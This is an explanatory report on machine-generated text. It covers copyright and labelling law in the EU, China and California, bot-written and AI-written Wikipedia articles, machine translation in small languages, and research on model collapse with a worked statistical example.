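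The Beijing Internet Court had taken a different view in April 2019. A law firm had used a legal database to generate a report automatically on court cases in the film industry. The court held that only a human creation could be a copyright work, and that neither the software's developer nor the user who entered the search terms was the report's author. The user's small contribution explains part of the difference from the Tencent case. But someone had designed the database's reports too, so the two rulings are hard to reconcile on the developer's role.

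The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output of current AI systems to be its author. The Office reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, and copyright protects only the way someone expresses them. People keep the copyright in their own writing if it remains recognisable in the result, and in creative changes they make to generated text. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, in a case about a picture, confirmed that a machine cannot be an author under American copyright law.

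American law would therefore treat the three texts differently. The people who wrote the templates could probably claim copyright in their sentences, but anyone may repeat the score and the scorers. Nobody would own an article generated from a title. The writer of a revised draft would own whatever human expression survived the revision, though it might be hard to separate from the rest.

Under the more generous rule in Britain's 1988 copyright act, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. Depending on the facts, that could be the person who wrote the prompt or the publisher.

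A lack of copyright is unlikely to deter content farms, because they earn their money from visits and a competitor can generate a similar article for a few cents anyway. Publishers are also still responsible for what they publish, so a company that prints a damaging falsehood about someone can't defend itself by arguing that the article has no author.

### The European rule and its exception

The main European rule on labels is Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and for those that publish the output. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

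Providers must put machine-readable marks in generated text and offer a way to detect them. An amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates that regulation to July. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), grammar correction and translation need no mark, but a paraphrase that changes the meaning, style or structure does.

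Publishers have had no such extension. If they use AI to generate or alter text that informs the public on "matters of public interest", they must say so in a label that readers can see without special tools. The duty does not apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception strictly. Reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a review by another AI system or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor approves the text. The publisher should also make it easy to find out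 who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

In Goffman's terms, the exception depends on the principal, not the author. A newspaper can publish an AI-generated article without a label as long as someone has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This spares careful publishers the distrust that labels cause, but it also means that European readers will often not learn that a model wrote what they are reading. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the voluntary code that accompanies the law lets media companies use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* reports that about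 190 organisations of all kinds had signed the code by the end of July.

### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are broader. Services that generate text must place a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. A user can ask for text without the visible notice but must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated text online must declare it. Platforms must look for hidden labels and other traces, and warn readers when they suspect that a post is AI-generated. The rules have no exception for text that an editor has checked and are not limited to matters of public interest.

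California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer labels and a detection tool for pictures, video and sound, but it does not cover text. Legislators postponed its start to 2 August 2026.

### A weather report and a content farm

Whether the EU's AI Act covers automated weather reports depends first on whether the software that writes them counts as AI. A preamble to the Act excludes systems that run only on rules defined by people, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a program that fills a template with temperatures and wind speeds.

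A grammar-based forecast generator such as FoG would be harder to classify. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists basic data processing among the exclusions, but systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge can count as AI even if they learn nothing from data. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticizes the official examples of what does and doesn't count as AI for following no obvious logic.

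Whether text written by a language model needs a label also depends on its subject, which has to merit public debate or scrutiny. The European Commission gives the example of a meteorological institute's storm warning on social media, which needs a label unless someone reviews it. It is less clear whether an ordinary forecast of light cloud or a routine match report needs one. A public safety warning that an official has approved needs no label.

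| Text | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template weather forecast, not reviewed | Probably no label | Unclear | No label |
| AI-generated storm warning, not reviewed | Label | Label | No label |
| AI-generated storm warning, checked by an official | No label | Label | No label |
| Content farm's articles on EU policy, not reviewed | Label | Label | No label |
| Content farm's articles on cleaning windows, not reviewed | Probably no label | Label | No label |

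The last two rows show that the European rule leaves out much of a content farm's output. Politics, health and consumer safety are on the Commission's list of public-interest topics, but most household tips and gemstone blogs would probably fall outside it. An article about non-existent hot springs probably would too, unless it raised a safety issue. Texts published before 2 August 2026 need no label either.

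A content farm that publishes on health or politics can avoid the label only by paying someone to check the facts, an expense its business model depends on avoiding. The exception also requires a real person or company to take responsibility for the text, so an invented editor would not be enough. Owners outside Europe must also comply if they expect European readers. Web hosts and social media platforms that only distribute the text have no labelling duty under Article 50, so the authorities have to find the farm's owner.

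The fines may not deter small operators. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. A content farm with a turnover of €500,000 could therefore be fined at most €15,000.

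## What happens when machine text becomes source material?

Wikipedia editors cite web pages, and companies train language models and translation programs on them, so an error on an unlabelled machine-written page can reach people who never visited it. Wikipedia is especially important because it takes its facts from other publications and is then used as training text itself.

### Lsjbot's millions of articles

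Rambot's output of articles on American towns was modest compared with that of Lsjbot, a program by the Swede Sverker Johansson, who began editing with bots in 2011. Lsjbot writes mainly about living organisms and about rivers, mountains and other places. It fills templates from databases, so Johansson could reuse the same data for another Wikipedia by writing the templates in its language. He did this in Swedish and in two languages of the Philippines, Waray and Cebuano, the latter his wife's native language.

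Lsjbot created the Swedish Wikipedia's millionth article on 15 June 2013, and had already written almost half of the others. By January 2019 it had produced 9.5 million articles across the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions. The Cebuano Wikipedia now has 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except the English one, but only 245 active users, or one for every 25,000 articles. The Waray edition has 1.27 million articles and about 80 active users.

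Critics complained that the articles were too short to be useful and lacked a human touch. Johansson answered that without the bot, young white men would write most articles and choose subjects that interested them. He had a point about coverage, since few volunteers would write about an obscure beetle in any language. But 245 people can't look after six million articles, and somebody has to correct an article when a database turns out to be wrong.

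The bot no longer creates articles in Swedish or Waray. Johansson said that "opinions shifted" among Swedish editors, while the Waray editors could not agree whether to allow automatic articles.

### AI-generated articles and the rules against them

In 2024 researchers at Princeton University ran two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on about 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created that August. They had set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the new English articles and smaller shares of new articles in German, French and Italian. If the detectors still wrongly flag 1% of human-written articles, at least 4% of the new English articles were AI-generated.

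The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, was critical of the study. It noted that only 45 of the articles, or 1.5%, were flagged by both detectors, and that most of these already carried a warning, for example about missing sources. It also pointed out that the researchers did not report how many of the AI-generated articles had survived. The 1.5% is probably an underestimate, because it excludes any article that either detector missed. But the warnings suggest that Wikipedia's ordinary checks were catching much of the worst material.

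The newest figures come from Wiki Education, an American non-profit that runs a programme in which university students write for Wikipedia as coursework. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles written in the organisation's programmes since 2022, or 5.8%. The most common fault was citing a real source that did not contain the claim, which an editor will miss if they only check that the source exists.

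By mid-2026 the AI detector Pangram was flagging just above 10% of the text that students added, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The share had peaked in spring 2025 and fallen after staff began sending warnings. Most flags concern drafts and exercises, so the 10% figure does not measure how much of the text in published articles is AI-generated. Some of the fall may also come from students disguising their use of AI, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses.

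When a detector flags a student's text, Wiki Education staff remove it from the live article and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the passage that supports it. Students who can do this may put the text back. Wiki Education doesn't treat the flag as proof, so a false alarm takes up some of an honest student's time but doesn't damage their reputation. This avoids much of the argument about detectors.

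The English Wikipedia as a whole has become stricter:

- In August 2025 editors agreed that suspected AI-generated articles could qualify for speedy deletion, without the usual discussion of about a week.
- On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, against using language models to generate new articles from scratch.
- On 20 March 2026 they extended the ban to existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the rule as prohibiting the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content".

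More than 40 editors discussed the March rule and overwhelmingly supported it, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use machine translation to translate articles from other language editions of Wikipedia. Since September 2026, the English edition's editing page has warned people who paste in text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot, and other editions got the same warning in October.

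Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules, and some welcome the technology. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes WikiVault, a tool that a Korean Wikipedia editor built with support from Wikimedia Korea and released in April 2025. It translates English articles into Korean and can draft new ones from an editor's description and source materials. Every edit made with it carries a tag in the article's history, so other editors can find and check these edits. Editors of the English edition have less information about AI text that people paste in secretly.

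### When the cited source is AI-generated

A ban on AI-generated articles does not stop volunteers from citing AI-generated news sites in articles they write themselves. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a post on a French blog about scientific information, reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to such sites. The references pointed to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 French-language sites that the news outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia therefore cited about one in nine of the sites on Next's list, an average of 14 times each.

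Not all 30,000 references are necessarily bad. Some content farms took over the addresses of real publications, so an old footnote may have pointed to a reporter's article when the editor added it. But a reader who clicks on it today may find something else. The English Wikipedia has had an automatic filter for possible AI-generated sources since 16 September 2026.

A citation in Wikipedia also makes a weak source look stronger. If a content farm invents a date and an editor copies it, later writers can cite Wikipedia for the date, and a chatbot may repeat it with a link to the Wikipedia article. Anyone who compares these pages will find that they agree, although the date in all of them came from the content farm.

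### Why small languages are most exposed

Suppose that a company machine-translates 50,000 web articles into two languages. The first language has 50 million human-written pages on the web, and the second has 5,000. The translations would make up 0.1% of the first language's web and 91% of the second's. The second language also has fewer readers who might notice errors in the translations.

For *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (2024), Brian Thompson and colleagues collected 6.4 billion sentences from the web that had a translation in at least one other language. About 57% of these sentences belonged to groups with versions in three or more languages, and translations in these groups were of lower quality, which suggests that machines had produced them. Texts that appeared in many languages were often short, simple articles of the kind sites publish for advertising income.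 The 57% figure covers only sentences with translations, but Thompson and colleagues concluded that in less widely used languages, machine-translated text also makes up a large part of all text online.

Translation programs learn from pairs of matching sentences, many of which developers collect from the web. If an old program always chose the wrong word for "harbour" and its translations were published on thousands of pages, a new program trained on those pages may learn the same error. In English or French, correct uses by human writers would outnumber the error, but in a language with few writers online, the error may be the most common usage in the training data.

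In 2025, Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over running it. People who did not speak the language had written nearly all the articles, increasingly with machine translation. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025.

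Judah's report is good evidence that the text was bad, but it doesn't measure how much the text harmed translation programs. The harm depends on how much of the text developers used, which they rarely disclose. Closing the edition leaves Greenlandic speakers without an encyclopaedia in their own language, though it's hard to see who would have repaired it.

Bot-written text poses a different risk. Even if Lsjbot's Cebuano sentences are correct, a program trained on the Cebuano Wikipedia would learn the language from millions of descriptions of species and rivers and hardly any arguments or jokes.

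### Model collapse in a bell curve

Repeated training on generated text can damage a model even if nobody makes a mistake. Researchers call this model collapse. In a simple statistical version, the heights of a population follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 cm. A program measures ten people and fits its own bell curve using their average and spread. It then draws ten invented people from this curve, fits a new curve to them, and so on.

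The spread tends to shrink because the program measures it around the average of the sample, and ten people are always at least as close to their own average as to the population's. Very tall people are also rare, so a sample of ten often contains none, and the next curve then makes them rarer still. With n people per sample, the average result over many runs is:

> variance after k rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

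The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the table converts the formula's results back into centimetres. In the last column, the program keeps all the data. It adds ten invented people in each round and fits the curve to the whole collection, including the ten real people.

| Rounds of fitting | New sample of 10 each time | New sample of 100 each time | Samples of 10, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
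| 0 | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 5 | 7.7 cm | 9.8 cm | 9.3 cm |
| 10 | 5.9 cm | 9.5 cm | 9.2 cm |
| 20 | 3.5 cm | 9.0 cm | 9.2 cm |
| 50 | 0.7 cm | 7.8 cm | 9.2 cm |

In the original population, one person in 44 is taller than 190 cm. With a spread of 5.9 cm and the same average, about one in 2,800 would be. The average also drifts, typically by 8 cm after ten rounds, so the program's output becomes more uniform and less accurate.

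A language model learns a far more complicated distribution, but it can lose rare material in the same way. An unusual word or a fact about a small village appears rarely in the training text and even less often in what the model generates. *SynthSentry* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that collapse cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of thinning everything evenly, and that a language model can stay fluent while losing facts, which would make the early stages easy to miss.

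Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous with an article in Nature. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version of the experiment, which newspapers seldom mentioned, they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original articles, and the models deteriorated much less.

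### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that older web text remains available when new models are released. They compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on the original data plus the output of all previous models. Small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse with the first method but not with the second. The researchers found the same difference in models that generate images and molecular structures.

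They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaces the old, but when the data accumulates, the error can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error after one round.

The last column of the height table shows why. The ten new people are half of the collection in the second round and a tenth of it in the tenth, so they change the curve less each time. The proportional loss of variance shrinks with the square of the round number, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. The average variance therefore never falls below 84% of the original, even after a million rounds, when almost everybody in the collection is invented.

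Later work has not fully settled the argument. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, which fits both experiments, but adds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. The two camps disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), count it as collapse if a fixed share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its training set grows, even if the model never gets worse. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in use.

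Large experiments suggest that the type of generated text matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of ordinary and generated text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model worked less well, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The difference may arise because a rephrased page still contains facts from a human writer.

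Training methods can also help. *ForTIFAI*, a 2025 paper on resisting collapse, changes training so that a model ignores words it already predicts with high confidence, since generated text contains too many of them. Models trained this way still collapsed, but only after training on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

### Which experiment resembles the web?

Accumulation better describes the web as a whole. Common Crawl keeps its old scans, so a developer in 2026 can still train on pages from 2019. People also continue to write new pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contain AI text, far below the 100% in the experiments with the worst results. Publishers also discard some of what models generate, which the simplest simulations leave out.

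The match isn't perfect. Old scans contain nothing about events after they were made, so a model has to learn about a 2026 election from newer web pages, more of which are machine-generated. A small language may have so little original text that keeping all of it helps only slightly. Dolezal and colleagues raise the open question of whether the damage seen when a model trains on its own output also occurs when many models train on one another's. The models may make different mistakes, which would dilute each one, but they could reinforce habits they share, such as a cheerful tone.

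Many developers deliberately generate text to train their models. According to Microsoft's December 2024 report on its model Phi-4, synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture, and web pages rewritten by a model another 15%. Microsoft chose and filtered this material, unlike a developer who collects whatever content farms publish. Dolezal and colleagues expect generated text on the web to have little effect on the later stages of training, because those stages mostly use newly produced data instead of the open web.

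Much less is known about how companies treat AI text they find online. They filter web pages for quality and remove duplicates, which should eliminate many bad AI pages along with bad human ones. A company could also recognise its own output by a watermark, and Google has tested one in a trial with 20 million Gemini chatbot responses. But the leading companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether they use watermarks this way.

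The most direct test on real web pages comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It counted expressions typical of ChatGPT in FineWeb, a collection of cleaned Common Crawl text that it released in 2024, and found that they had increased sharply since 2023. It also trained small models on separate Common Crawl scans, and those trained on the most recent scans did no worse than the others and perhaps slightly better. Hugging Face warned that this might not hold for much larger models, and AI text was also much rarer on the web then than in 2026.

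No one has shown that AI text on the web has made a deployed model worse. The leading models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, while the AI share of the web rose, so any harm was smaller than the gains from better methods and more computing power. There could still be harm in areas that general tests barely cover, such as rare facts or languages with few speakers. To find out, a developer would have to train the same large model twice, once with AI-generated pages and once without them. This would be expensive, and the second set of training data would still include any AI-generated pages that the detection software missed.
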